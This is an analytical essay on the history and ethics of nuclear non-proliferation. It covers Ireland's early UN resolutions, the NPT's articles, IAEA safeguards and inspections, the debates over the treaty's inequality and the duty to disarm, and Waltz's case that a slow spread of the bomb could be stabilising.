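The campaign for a treaty began with Ireland, which had no nuclear industry and did not want a bomb. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, made the case to a United Nations committee in October 1958 (*Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken*, 1958). He called the loss of the Baruch Plan "a great tragedy". Since the great powers could not abolish the bomb quickly, he wanted them at least to stop the danger from growing.

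Aiken thought the danger would grow faster than the number of owners. The existing owners were large urban countries with much to lose and enemies who could hit back. As the bomb became cheaper, it would reach states with less to lose. The first of two hostile neighbours to get it would have an enormous but temporary advantage, and a strong temptation to use the bomb before that advantage ended. Revolutionary groups would eventually get it too. Because great powers tend to take sides in local wars, a single old-fashioned bomb used in one might start a general war.

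He meant the restriction to last only until nuclear weapons were abolished, and he hoped the United Nations would slowly become a system of world government. His goal was roughly the same as Einstein's, but he thought it unsafe to wait for it.

The objection Aiken took most seriously was that nobody could reliably find a hidden bomb, so a nuclear power might secretly give one to an ally. He replied that no government would want to, because it would be giving away part of its own power. This was a good guess about finished weapons, but it was wrong about plants and know-how, which the Soviet Union was then supplying to China.

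The wording of the Irish proposals hardened over the next three years. In 1958 Aiken denied that he wanted to give some states a right to the bomb and refuse it to others. The following year Boland, Ireland's representative at the United Nations, asked for an agreement under which "the present nuclear Powers would remain the sole possessors of such weapons". The 1961 resolution no longer mentioned temporary or voluntary measures. States without the bomb were to renounce it permanently, while Aiken's goal of abolition remained secondary.

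Most of the resistance came from NATO, the American-led alliance. In the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll explains that the allies feared Aiken's proposal would jeopardise American plans to share nuclear weapons with them. Those plans later included a Multilateral Force, a nuclear-armed fleet with crews from several NATO countries. When Aiken tested opinion in 1958, 37 states voted for a single paragraph on the danger of nuclear weapons spreading, and 44 abstained. Two years later, a vote had 68 in favour and 26 abstaining, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1960).

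The Kennedy administration then persuaded its allies to support the proposal. According to The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*, the General Assembly adopted the third resolution unanimously on 4 December 1961. It was adopted by acclamation, so the Irish avoided a recorded objection from France. The resolution called for a treaty in which nuclear states would promise not to give nuclear weapons to others, and other states would promise not to make or acquire them. These promises became the first two articles of the NPT.

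### Wohlstetter's N+1 country

Wohlstetter gave the problem its best-known name in his 1961 article "Nuclear Sharing: NATO and the N+1 Country". If N is the number of states with the bomb, N+1 is the next to get it. A government about to build a bomb tends to think the trouble will start with the country after it. Sokolski explains that Wohlstetter considered this a major mistake, because the new owner was already a problem for its allies.

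Wohlstetter was writing mainly about Western Europe. In later work he argued that the Soviet Union could neutralise France's entire nuclear force with a small percentage of its own forces, while France would struggle to keep that force credible without running down its conventional army. He wanted few countries to have nuclear weapons, with the United States remaining one of them, and thought allies would be safer under the American nuclear umbrella, the promise that the United States would answer an attack on them with its own weapons. In The National Interest's *Rethinking N+1*, Brad Roberts adds that Wohlstetter expected disarmament to feed Soviet ambitions, and that he gave export controls and modest arms control only a supporting role.

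The weak point is the American nuclear umbrella, which reduces allies' need for their own bombs only if they trust it. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris, and Wohlstetter's writing about the cost of a French force does not remove that doubt. An ally that shares his doubt may accept a small and expensive force as better than nothing.

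Some American officials wanted to make exceptions for friendly countries. Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, recalls that in 1965 William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, replied that the case for limited spread wrongly assumed that Washington could choose which countries got the bomb, and that it could then stay out of any war in which those countries might use it. Time's *NUCLEAR PROLIFERATION* described a related fear, that a small power might launch a nuclear strike to force a larger one to defend it.

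Dalton adds that a friendly country's bomb is likely to outlast the friendship. The Soviet Union helped China build a bomb, and the two countries fought on their border in 1969. The United States overlooked Pakistan's programme in the 1980s because it wanted help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and Pakistan later became a source of bomb technology for North Korea, Iran and Libya. These cases count heavily against any plan to arm friends selectively. The argument for doing so has still returned, and there is some public debate about building a national bomb in Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine.

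### Kennedy's forecast and the Gilpatric Committee

In March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban. He answered that he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful," there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

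By 1975 there were seven nuclear states, counting Israel's undeclared arsenal and India's single test. Kennedy's forecast was conditional, and a partial test ban followed within months, so this count does not prove him wrong. Nor does it prove that treaties kept the number down. Other forecasters had less excuse for overestimating. Wohlstetter recalled in a 1976 essay that the chemist Harold Urey had expected half a dozen nuclear states in as few as five years after the war, and that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had expected a dozen or more states to acquire the bomb in perhaps six years. Such forecasts were more reliable about which countries could build a bomb than about which would choose to.

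China's first test, in October 1964, made the question urgent. President Johnson asked ten advisers, led by former deputy secretary of defence Roswell Gilpatric, to study it. Members of the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, usually called the Gilpatric Committee, had mixed opinions at first but reached a unanimous conclusion. They reported in January 1965 that new arsenals would endanger the United States even if friendly countries held them. They expected an Indian or Japanese bomb, though it could seem a useful counterweight to China's, to prompt decisions to build bombs in Pakistan, Israel and Egypt, and then probably in Germany and the rest of Europe. They also expected that as bombs spread, American influence would shrink and Americans would want to retreat into isolation, which would not make them safer.

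They recommended a treaty as wide as possible, backed by different offers and threats for each country. India might get a promise of American action if someone attacked it with nuclear weapons, along with help for prestigious scientific projects. The United States should warn Israel that American assurances would end if Israel built a bomb. They also thought that other states would not forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely while the superpowers continued their arms race, and suggested cutting both sides' strategic forces by perhaps 30%.

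The report's effect on policy is uncertain. Johnson restricted it to a handful of officials, and the government never formally issued the order drafted to carry it out. But the report named seven countries that might need strong pressure to join a treaty, and their later choices roughly show how far its aims were met. West Germany, Japan, Sweden and Egypt joined as non-nuclear states. France joined only in 1992, as a nuclear state, and India and Israel have never joined.

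### Why two rivals wanted the same treaty

The committee guessed that the Soviet Union would cooperate because a growing number of its neighbours might soon be able to build a bomb. Of these, Moscow worried most about West Germany, and O'Driscoll notes that Moscow opposed any arrangement that brought the West Germans closer to controlling nuclear weapons.

American motives went beyond fear of any one country. The historian Francis Gavin's "Strategies of Inhibition" (2015) argues that preventing the spread of the bomb was a central aim of American strategy in its own right, and that Washington pursued it against friends as well as enemies, using security guarantees, sanctions and sometimes threats of force. Nuclear weapons can let a weak country defy a strong one, so a power with worldwide commitments loses a good deal of its freedom to act when they spread. The Gilpatric Committee's fear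 of losing influence fits Gavin's account well.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, also writing in 2015, describe the result as collusion. On their account, the superpowers behaved rather like rival firms in a cartel, which compete but work together to keep newcomers out. Moscow had more to lose from a German bomb than Washington had to gain, so each side benefited from restraining its own allies if the other did the same.

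The negotiations largely support this view. The Multilateral Force was the main obstacle, because the Soviet government saw it as a way for West Germany to get the bomb. After the United States let the project lapse, the two governments submitted identical drafts in August 1967. But they did not get everything they wanted. Their drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble and had no time limit. Mexico and other states without the bomb won an article on disarmament, and the final text required members to decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty.

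### Why states without the bomb signed

A country without the bomb is usually safer if its neighbours do not have one either. The treaty let each government renounce the bomb in return for the same promise from countries it feared, and inspections made that promise easier to believe. This is why the Gilpatric Committee thought that pressure on individual countries would probably fail without a broad prohibition.

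Alliance guarantees gave other governments a substitute for a bomb of their own. The committee wanted to reaffirm the American commitment to defend Japan. It also suggested warning the West Germans that American troops would leave if their country acquired its own nuclear weapons. Betts (2025) points out that an ally that left the treaty now to build a bomb would face international sanctions, and that because a new arsenal takes time to build, a local enemy would have a reason to attack before it was ready.

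The third inducement was access to reactors and fuel, which mattered most to governments that expected nuclear power to make them rich. The inducements fell short for India, which did not join the treaty. It had a nuclear-armed rival next door and no security guarantee it was willing to rely on.

### The bargain, article by article

The members give their reasons fairly directly in the treaty, which the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) publishes as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

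| Article | Who makes the promise | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | Not to give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help other states to make them |
| II | All other members | Not to receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons |
| III | All other members; every exporter | To accept IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material; to export to non-nuclear states only under safeguards |
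| IV | All members | To respect a right to peaceful nuclear energy and share the technology as fully as possible |
| VI | All members | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| X | All members | To give three months' notice, with reasons, before leaving |

Article IX fixes the number at five by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India, which tested later, could join only by giving up its bombs.

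Article I, as printed in the IAEA Bulletin's *Text of the NPT* (1985), forbids nuclear states to transfer weapons or "control over such weapons", but it does not forbid them to station weapons on an ally's soil. The United States can therefore keep bombs in Europe and train allied pilots to drop them, as long as Americans hold the bombs in peacetime. Some of the agreement on the treaty depended on leaving awkward questions open. Ifri's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* attributes the treaty's success to a final text that met the concerns of the superpowers, both alliances and the non-aligned states.

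Article II bans making a bomb but does not define what counts as making one. Article III requires safeguards only on peaceful uses, so the standard safeguards agreement allows a state to withdraw uranium from safeguards to fuel a submarine reactor, once it has agreed arrangements with the IAEA.

Governments have argued longest over Article IV. Many hold that the right to peaceful energy includes enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. Sokolski writes that Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, also a strategist, thought this reading dangerous and legally untenable. They argued that the treaty promotes the benefits of nuclear energy, and they saw no benefit in uneconomic plants that bring a state close to a bomb. Their point about safety is strong, but their legal case is weaker because the article does not prohibit any specific technology and requires only that peaceful work comply with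 the bans in Articles I and II.

Article VI sets no deadline, and the quarrel over fairness is mainly about whether the nuclear states have honoured it. Article X lets a member leave if it judges that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. When the first 25 years ran out in 1995, members made the treaty permanent. In an article reposted by nuclear-news as *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (2026), Frank von Hippel and Seyed Hossein Mousavian recall that the United States and Russia were then dismantling about 3,000 warheads a year between them, so disarmament seemed within sight.

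### Following one cylinder of uranium

Suppose a company in a non-nuclear member state imports a standard cylinder of natural uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use. The cylinder holds about 12.5 tonnes, including some 8.5 tonnes of uranium. An enrichment plant could turn this into about a tonne of power-reactor fuel. By enriching the uranium further, it could instead produce about 47 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or between one and two significant quantities.

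**Declaration.** Full safeguards start only when uranium is pure enough for an enrichment plant or fuel factory, so IAEA inspectors do not keep accounts at the mine. Once safeguards apply, a country that exports a cylinder of uranium reports the shipment, the importing country reports its arrival, and the IAEA compares the two reports. The importer must also supply the design of the plant that will use the uranium. Comparing reports can expose a false one from either country, but it cannot expose uranium that a country mines and processes in secret, because no other country reports on it.

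**Accounting.** About once a year the plant's operators measure everything they have, and inspectors check the result against the books:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

With perfect instruments, an honest plant would find no gap between its records and the material it measures. In practice, scales and samples have errors and some uranium sticks to the pipes, so inspectors have to decide whether a gap is too large to be innocent. This is easy for one cylinder but much harder at a large plant, and hardest where operators separate plutonium. Measurement error at a reprocessing plant is usually assumed to be about 1%. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1% error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An annual balance alone could therefore miss the loss of several bombs' worth, which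 is why inspectors there also need frequent interim checks and constant monitoring.

**Seals and cameras.** While the cylinder is in storage, inspectors can seal it and train a camera on it. A broken seal shows that someone has opened the cylinder, and the pictures show whether anyone has moved it. Neither can stop the owner from opening or moving it. When North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras in December 2002, the agency could only report it.

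IAEA inspectors weigh cylinders of uranium, measure the radiation coming through the steel to check the enrichment, and wipe surfaces for dust. A laboratory can identify tiny particles of highly enriched uranium in that dust, so inspectors are likely to find out if a plant has secretly enriched beyond its declared level. The agency aims to detect the diversion of unused highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium within a month, and of natural or low-enriched uranium within a year. Its routine visits cover agreed points in declared plants. It may ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it has rarely done so and cannot force a state to admit its inspectors.

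Wohlstetter pointed out in his 1976 essay that even under faultless inspection, a state could lawfully stockpile plutonium and come within hours of a bomb, without diverting anything for inspectors to detect. He thought such a state could be closer to exploding a plutonium bomb than the United States had been in the spring of 1947, when American bombs were in pieces and the country had no skilled teams to assemble them.

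After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a large secret programme alongside its declared one. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model for a second agreement that gives inspectors wider access. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research and its workshops for items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' if they are already on a nuclear site. They can also take dust samples well away from declared material.

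In *IAEA Safeguards and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Hibbs (2024) describes two aims of inspection under the NPT, which are to account for the material a state has declared and to gain confidence that it has no other. The Additional Protocol mainly serves the second aim. It makes it much harder to hide a complete route from mine to bomb, but does not let inspectors search a country at will. The protocol is voluntary, and although more than 140 states have one in force, Brazil, which enriches uranium, has long refused to adopt one.

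**Export rules.** An enrichment plant needs special metals, pumps and electronics, and few countries make all of them. India's 1974 test showed how loosely suppliers had been selling, because its bomb programme had used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes. Wohlstetter calculated that the United States had shipped about five tons of highly enriched uranium abroad, perhaps enough for 300 bombs. West Germany alone received 2,710 kg from 1968 to 1976.

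Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agree not to sell nuclear equipment or material to a non-nuclear state unless the IAEA safeguards all its nuclear activities, and to take special care when exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. A second list covers goods that have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Members tell one another when they refuse a sale, which can reveal a suspicious pattern of orders and discourages others from making the sale instead. But the rules are not a treaty, and each government enforces them through its own laws. Members can also agree to exceptions, as they did for India in 2008.

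If some of the cylinder's uranium goes missing and the state will not explain, the inspectors report their findings to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. The board can find the state in breach and report it to the Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. The Council does not have to act. Its five permanent members are also the five recognised nuclear states, and any of them can still use the veto, which Baruch attacked in 1946, to protect a friendly state. Some governments act without waiting for the Council. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, one day after the board found that Iran had not cooperated fully.

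### Back to the design of 1946

Wohlstetter observed that the world had come to rely on "exactly the scheme regarded as unworkable" by Oppenheimer and his colleagues. They had expected to need 300 inspectors for one gaseous-diffusion plant, while the IAEA has a few hundred for about 1,300 sites. Cameras, automatic monitors and dust analysis, most of which the board of 1946 could not have foreseen, have made this possible. The agency also needs fewer inspectors because they try to establish where the material is and leave governments to judge what its owner intends.

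Money is now a more pressing limit. The head of the IAEA's safeguards department, whose staff apply safeguards in 192 states, describes his working conditions as more complex and financially strained than ever (Madden, 2026, *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*).

The board's objection to national ownership has held up better than its estimate of numbers. Under the 1946 plan, a national enrichment plant would itself have been a warning, and other governments would have had a year or more to respond. Under the NPT, a member can lawfully build the plant, accumulate enriched uranium under inspection and then give three months' notice of withdrawal. Even if the inspectors reported everything accurately, other governments might have only weeks to respond.

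One large advantage of the later design is that governments accepted it. It required the Soviet Union and the United States to give up almost nothing they had, and it let other countries keep their mines, reactors and fuel plants. To address the shortage of warning time, the Wohlstetters proposed confining enrichment, reprocessing and bomb-usable fuel to countries that already had the bomb. That would lengthen the warning, but it would also extend the privilege of the five from weapons to fuel, which countries such as Japan and Brazil have refused to accept.

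## The case for one rule for all states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but bans them for more than 180 others. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons apply the same ban to all their members. Many governments think the nuclear rule is unjust, including many that have never wanted a bomb.

Tannenwald argues in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that states can accept an unequal rule as fair if there is a principled reason for the inequality. In the NPT, that reason is an exchange: most members forgo the bomb, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament. If the five do not intend to keep that promise, the inequality serves only the self-interest of a few powerful states, and she expects the rule to lose its legitimacy. She reports that states without the bomb already see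 the treaty as a way to manage a nuclear-armed world for the benefit of the five, although it was supposed to lead to a disarmed one.

They complain that some states own nuclear weapons and others shelter under an ally's, while the rest have to rely on law and morality for protection. They also object to unequal inspection. The IAEA checks that no new state builds a bomb, but no agency checks that the owners are disarming, and the owners have rejected proposals to create one. Inspections are compulsory for states without the bomb but voluntary for the five recognised nuclear powers, which open only a tiny fraction of their plants to inspectors.

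Christopher Ford, in the Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots*, observes that critics of this discrimination draw opposite conclusions from it. Some want to abolish nuclear weapons, and others want to let more countries have them. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Is It's Not Fair a Childish Response to Being Denied Nuclear Weapons* quotes Ford dismissing the complaint itself as "a cynical rationalization for the destabilizing pursuit of dangerous capabilities". That may describe some governments, but Tannenwald points out that states with no interest in a bomb regularly make the same complaint. Even France, which already had the bomb and kept it, made it. In a note quoted by Dombey in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the French embassy in Washington objected that the draft treaty "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the non-nuclear nations.

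### India's demand for equal security

India decided in 1968 not to sign the treaty. China had attacked India in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later, and Indian leaders had sought an international guarantee of their security but failed to get one. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, and five more on 11 and 13 May 1998. That autumn Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in Foreign Affairs.

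*Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998) starts from the principle that every nation's security interests are equal and legitimate. The five recognised nuclear powers insist on keeping their weapons, so they evidently believe that deterrence works. Singh asks why it would work in the West but not in India, and why India's bombs would be dangerous if those of the five powers make the world safer. He concludes that the world must choose between disarmament and equal security for everyone. In his view, the choice narrowed in 1995, when members extended the NPT permanently and without conditions, because this legitimised the five arsenals for ever.

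Singh used "nuclear apartheid" to mean unequal protection as much as unequal ownership. He said that nuclear powers protected everyone from Vancouver to Vladivostok, that Japan, South Korea and Australasia were also under American nuclear protection, and that China had its own weapons, which left out only Africa and southern Asia. This is a better argument than a complaint about the number of owners, because it explains why West Germany could accept the treaty and India could not. Singh added that China had violated the treaty by helping Pakistan towards a bomb, and that nobody had penalised China for it.

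He could also point to India's long record of proposing equal rules. In 1954 India called for an end to nuclear testing, in 1965 for a non-discriminatory treaty against the spread of the bomb, and in 1988 for a phased programme of abolition. After its own tests it announced a moratorium and offered to sign agreements against first use.

Singh's principle permits much more than he wanted, because it applies to all states. Pakistan tested its own bombs on 28 and 30 May 1998. It faced a larger neighbour that had just demonstrated a nuclear arsenal, and southern Asia was outside every nuclear umbrella on Singh's own map. If security interests are equal, Pakistan had the same right to a bomb as India, and Chinese help merely corrected an inequality. Yet Singh lists that help among the injuries done to India.

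Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, examines six moral arguments that governments have used for acquiring the bomb, including this appeal to consistency. He finds most of them badly flawed. He considers self-defence and supreme emergency the most convincing, but would limit even these severely. A state would first have to exhaust its reasonable diplomatic and conventional military options against a radical enemy. It would also have to answer to its own people, avoid using the bomb for blackmail, refuse to help others get one, and work to end the conflict so that it could disarm quickly.

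India's case is stronger as a claim of self-defence than as a claim about fairness, but self-defence depends on the size of the threat. In Himal Southasian's *India doomsday clock*, a critic of the tests argued that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved. The critic also thought that the talk of apartheid had nothing to do with the government's reasons for testing. Singh denied that the government had tested to win votes, saying that one simple device would have satisfied the public. That is a fair point about the range of devices India tested, but it does not show that the threat to India had grown.

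### The duty to disarm

Governments can also remove the double standard by disarming the states that already have nuclear weapons. Bass thinks much of the case against new arsenals also applies to existing ones, and that every nuclear-armed state has a duty to work towards disarmament.

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges found no outright prohibition in treaties or customary law. They split seven to seven on whether threat or use would generally violate the laws of war, and the court's president broke the tie by voting that it would. But the court could not decide whether threat or use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

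The judges said unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" those talks. Article VI mentions only the pursuit, so the court had added a duty to reach a result. India was among the countries that had asked for the court's view, and Singh welcomed the finding, noting that all the other nuclear powers had decried it. The opinion is not binding, sets no deadline and does not declare the possession of nuclear weapons illegal.

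States without the bomb then wrote their own rule. In July 2017, 122 of them endorsed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans developing, testing, producing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, with no exception for any state. It came into force in 2021, and according to *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026), a United Nations report reposted by nuclear-news, it now has 75 parties and 26 other signatories, together a majority of the world's countries. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. A treaty binds only its members, and nearly all of these had already renounced the bomb under the NPT, so the ban has not yet removed any warheads. Its supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons as disreputable as poison gas.

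The treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Its president was Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, which had dismantled its own bombs. He said it "defies credibility" to think states can keep nuclear weapons for ever without anyone using them, deliberately or by accident. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), the members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

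The declaration challenges "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and calls on every other state to join the treaty (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). The Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki writes in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (2026) that it also expresses alarm at talk that makes the spread of the bomb seem normal. The members therefore reject both Singh's conclusion and the privilege of the five. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons said that more countries took part than in any earlier meeting of the members (statement reposted by nuclear-news as *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*, 2026). Consensus was easier to reach than at an NPT conference, though, because no nuclear-armed state was a member, so none could object.

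Einstein wanted no nation to own the bomb, but he accepted an American stockpile for deterrence until a world government could replace it. Oppenheimer wanted one rule for every state, including the United States, but in 1948 he rejected a ban with only modest inspection because he thought it would increase suspicion.

### Nye's defence of inequality

The best defence of unequal possession comes from Joseph Nye, who ran non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration. He wrote about the subject in "NPT: The Logic of Inequality" (*Foreign Policy*, 1985) and in a book on nuclear ethics at about the same time. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), he argues mainly from consequences and does not claim that the owners deserve their weapons. He thinks that the further the bomb spreads, the greater the danger to everyone, including countries that want one.

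More owners mean more chances of an accident, more players in a crisis, and more difficulty agreeing on controls later. Regions differ in how often they have civil wars and coups, and in how firmly civilians control the armed forces, so Nye does not expect every new owner to be as careful as the old ones. A country developing the bomb also passes through what he calls a "valley of vulnerability", when it has alarmed its enemies but cannot yet deter them. Nye is answering Waltz, who held that the spread of the bomb would make regional rivals more prudent. In a newspaper column, Nye (2022) concluded that all countries would gain more in the long term from a strong non-proliferation regime than from their own arsenals.

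His acceptance of nuclear deterrence is conditional. He sets five rules for states that have the bomb:

1. treat self-defence as a just but limited cause;
2. never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons;
3. keep harm to innocent people to a minimum;
4. reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term;
5. try to rely less on nuclear weapons over time.

He also defends promises to protect allies, partly because they give those allies less reason to build bombs.

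Suppose an unequal rule is legitimate when the states it excludes are safer under it than they would be if every state could have the bomb. The NPT probably passes that test for most countries. Ireland has no nuclear-armed enemy next door and benefits whenever another state forgoes the bomb. India in 1968 already had such an enemy in China, and the treaty would have barred India from building a bomb without restricting China's arsenal. Nye has a good answer to Singh's general principle, since a world in which every state used its equal right would be more dangerous for nearly all of them. That answer is weaker for a country in India's position, unless it has a security guarantee it can believe.

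Ukraine is the hardest recent case. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 it agreed to send its Soviet weapons to Russia, in return for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States about its sovereignty and borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Nye replies that Ukraine could not have used the weapons without reworking the fissile material, and that trying to do so might have led Russia to invade sooner. He may well be right, but this shows only that keeping the weapons would also have been risky. Ukraine followed the rule and did not get the security that was supposed to come with it.

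The argument also has a gap, because Nye compares nine nuclear states with many more, whereas supporters of the prohibition treaty compare nine with none. Showing that twenty would be worse than nine does not show that nine are acceptable. He answers that abolition is a worthy long-term goal but out of reach for now, because nobody can abolish the knowledge and nine very different governments would have to act together. On this view, unequal possession is to be tolerated while the nuclear states reduce the danger, so it matters a great deal whether they are doing so.

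Nye borrows some arithmetic from the physicist Richard Garwin that makes the same point. If *p* is the chance of nuclear war this year and *r* is the fraction of that chance left after each further year, then

*total chance over all future years ≈ p ÷ (1 − r)*

If the risk is 1% this year and falls by a tenth every year (*r* = 0.9), the total risk comes to about 10%, however long the world lasts. If it stays at 1% a year, the total reaches 63% within a century and keeps rising. Nobody knows the real figures, and Nye warns against treating the years as independent, since leaders frightened by the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 behaved more carefully in 1963. Even so, his defence depends on the risk falling, and a long peace so far is not enough. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a reply from the same year, argues that nuclear-armed states cannot meet his conditions in today's more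 complex world.

### Whether the owners are disarming

By the crudest measure, the number of warheads, the world has disarmed a great deal. The total fell by more than four-fifths, from about 70,000 at its peak in 1986 to what Kristensen and Korda estimate was 12,187 in January 2026.

Most of that fall happened long ago. Nye's figure in 2023 was already about thirteen thousand, so the total has since dropped by only a few hundred a year, compared with thousands a year in the mid-1990s. The total also includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled, so it can keep falling while the number ready for use rises. Nye writes that countries continue to modernise their arsenals.

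New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, has also ended. It allowed Russia and the United States 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, meaning long-range weapons ready for use, until it expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Khalilur Rahman, president of the UN General Assembly, said this left strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

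In May the members of the NPT failed to agree on how to respond. Diplomats from 130 states had spent four weeks in New York at the treaty's eleventh review conference. On 22 May its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that he would not put the eight-page final draft to them because he saw no consensus. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that he cited as "a very important reason" a sentence in paragraph 15 stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping a passage that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear plants.

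This was the third such conference in a row to end without an agreed document:

| Year | What the members could not agree on | Who refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | The United States |
| 2022 | References to Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station | Russia |
| 2026 | The wording on Iran, among other disputes | Iran and the United States, on opposite sides |

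Each time, the main dispute was over a regional conflict rather than the number of warheads, so the three failures are weak evidence that broken promises under Article VI are wrecking the treaty. They do have some connection to inequality, since each dispute involved one of the five recognised powers, and Iran complained that two nuclear-armed states had bombed a state without the bomb. Many other members wanted the document to record concern that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

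So the treaty does fairly well at keeping the excluded states safe but, at present, badly on disarmament. That poor record weakens the five recognised nuclear states when they ask other countries to accept stricter controls. It does not give every excluded state a right to the bomb, because its neighbours would bear much of the risk and have broken no promise. The political scientist Harald Müller, in the Hiroshima Report (2013), argued that resentment over inequality divides the members just when they most need to act together against a violator. He blamed the quarrel between Western and non-aligned states for blocking proposals to make the Additional Protocol compulsory and to agree on a response to withdrawals from the treaty.

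Sceptics reply that governments decide whether to build a bomb by looking at their enemies, and pay little attention to whether Washington keeps its word on disarmament. The 1990s partly support them, since India and Pakistan tested bombs while Russia and the United States were scrapping thousands of warheads. Singh would have said that the five were reducing their arsenals while making their right to them permanent. Disarmament by the five might therefore do little to dissuade a government that feels threatened, but it might still help persuade the other members to accept tougher inspections.

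## Whether more nuclear states make war more or less likely

Aiken, the Gilpatric Committee and Nye all assumed that nuclear war becomes more likely as more states get the bomb. But the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that the world would become more peaceful if the number of nuclear states grew slowly. If he was right, states that forgo the bomb give up protection that would also calm their neighbours, and strict controls on nuclear material may do harm.

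Kenneth Waltz thought a gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than none. He also thought it was better than a rapid spread, because governments need time to learn to live with the weapons. He expected ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states eventually. He did not want bombs handed out, but he wanted the United States to oppose some new programmes and quietly accept others.

### Waltz's premises

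Waltz started from the fact that no world government protects states from one another, so each must look after its own security. He argued that wars become rarer as the harm they would do grows relative to what a government can gain. Einstein had started from the same fact and concluded that war was certain. Waltz thought the bomb had increased the potential harm so much that this conclusion no longer followed.

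His next premise is that wars come mostly from miscalculation. In 1914 Germany and France each hoped to win, although both believed their forces were about equal. In his view, leaders facing a nuclear enemy have an easier judgment to make, because they only need to predict whether they might lose one city or ten, rather than how a campaign will go.

Waltz also held that a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. A country deters by being able to punish an attacker, even if it would lose the war, and the attacker need only suspect that a few bombs would survive. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that it could destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. Waltz suggested that a poor country might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies. He expected new nuclear states to avoid expensive arms races, because a country that can do unacceptable damage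 gains nothing by matching its enemy's numbers.

Finally, he thought the rulers' character mattered little. They did not have to be wise or even very rational, as long as they were unwilling to run catastrophic risks. His examples were Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, who talked wildly but became cautious when a foreign power might threaten their rule.

The long peace between the great powers fits this argument but does not prove it, partly because Waltz attributed that peace to bipolarity as well as nuclear weapons. He thought threats were easier to judge when power was divided between two dominant states. Bipolarity ended with the Soviet Union in 1991, and the great powers still have not fought each other directly. This is some evidence that nuclear weapons helped keep the peace, though trade and American military dominance may also have contributed.

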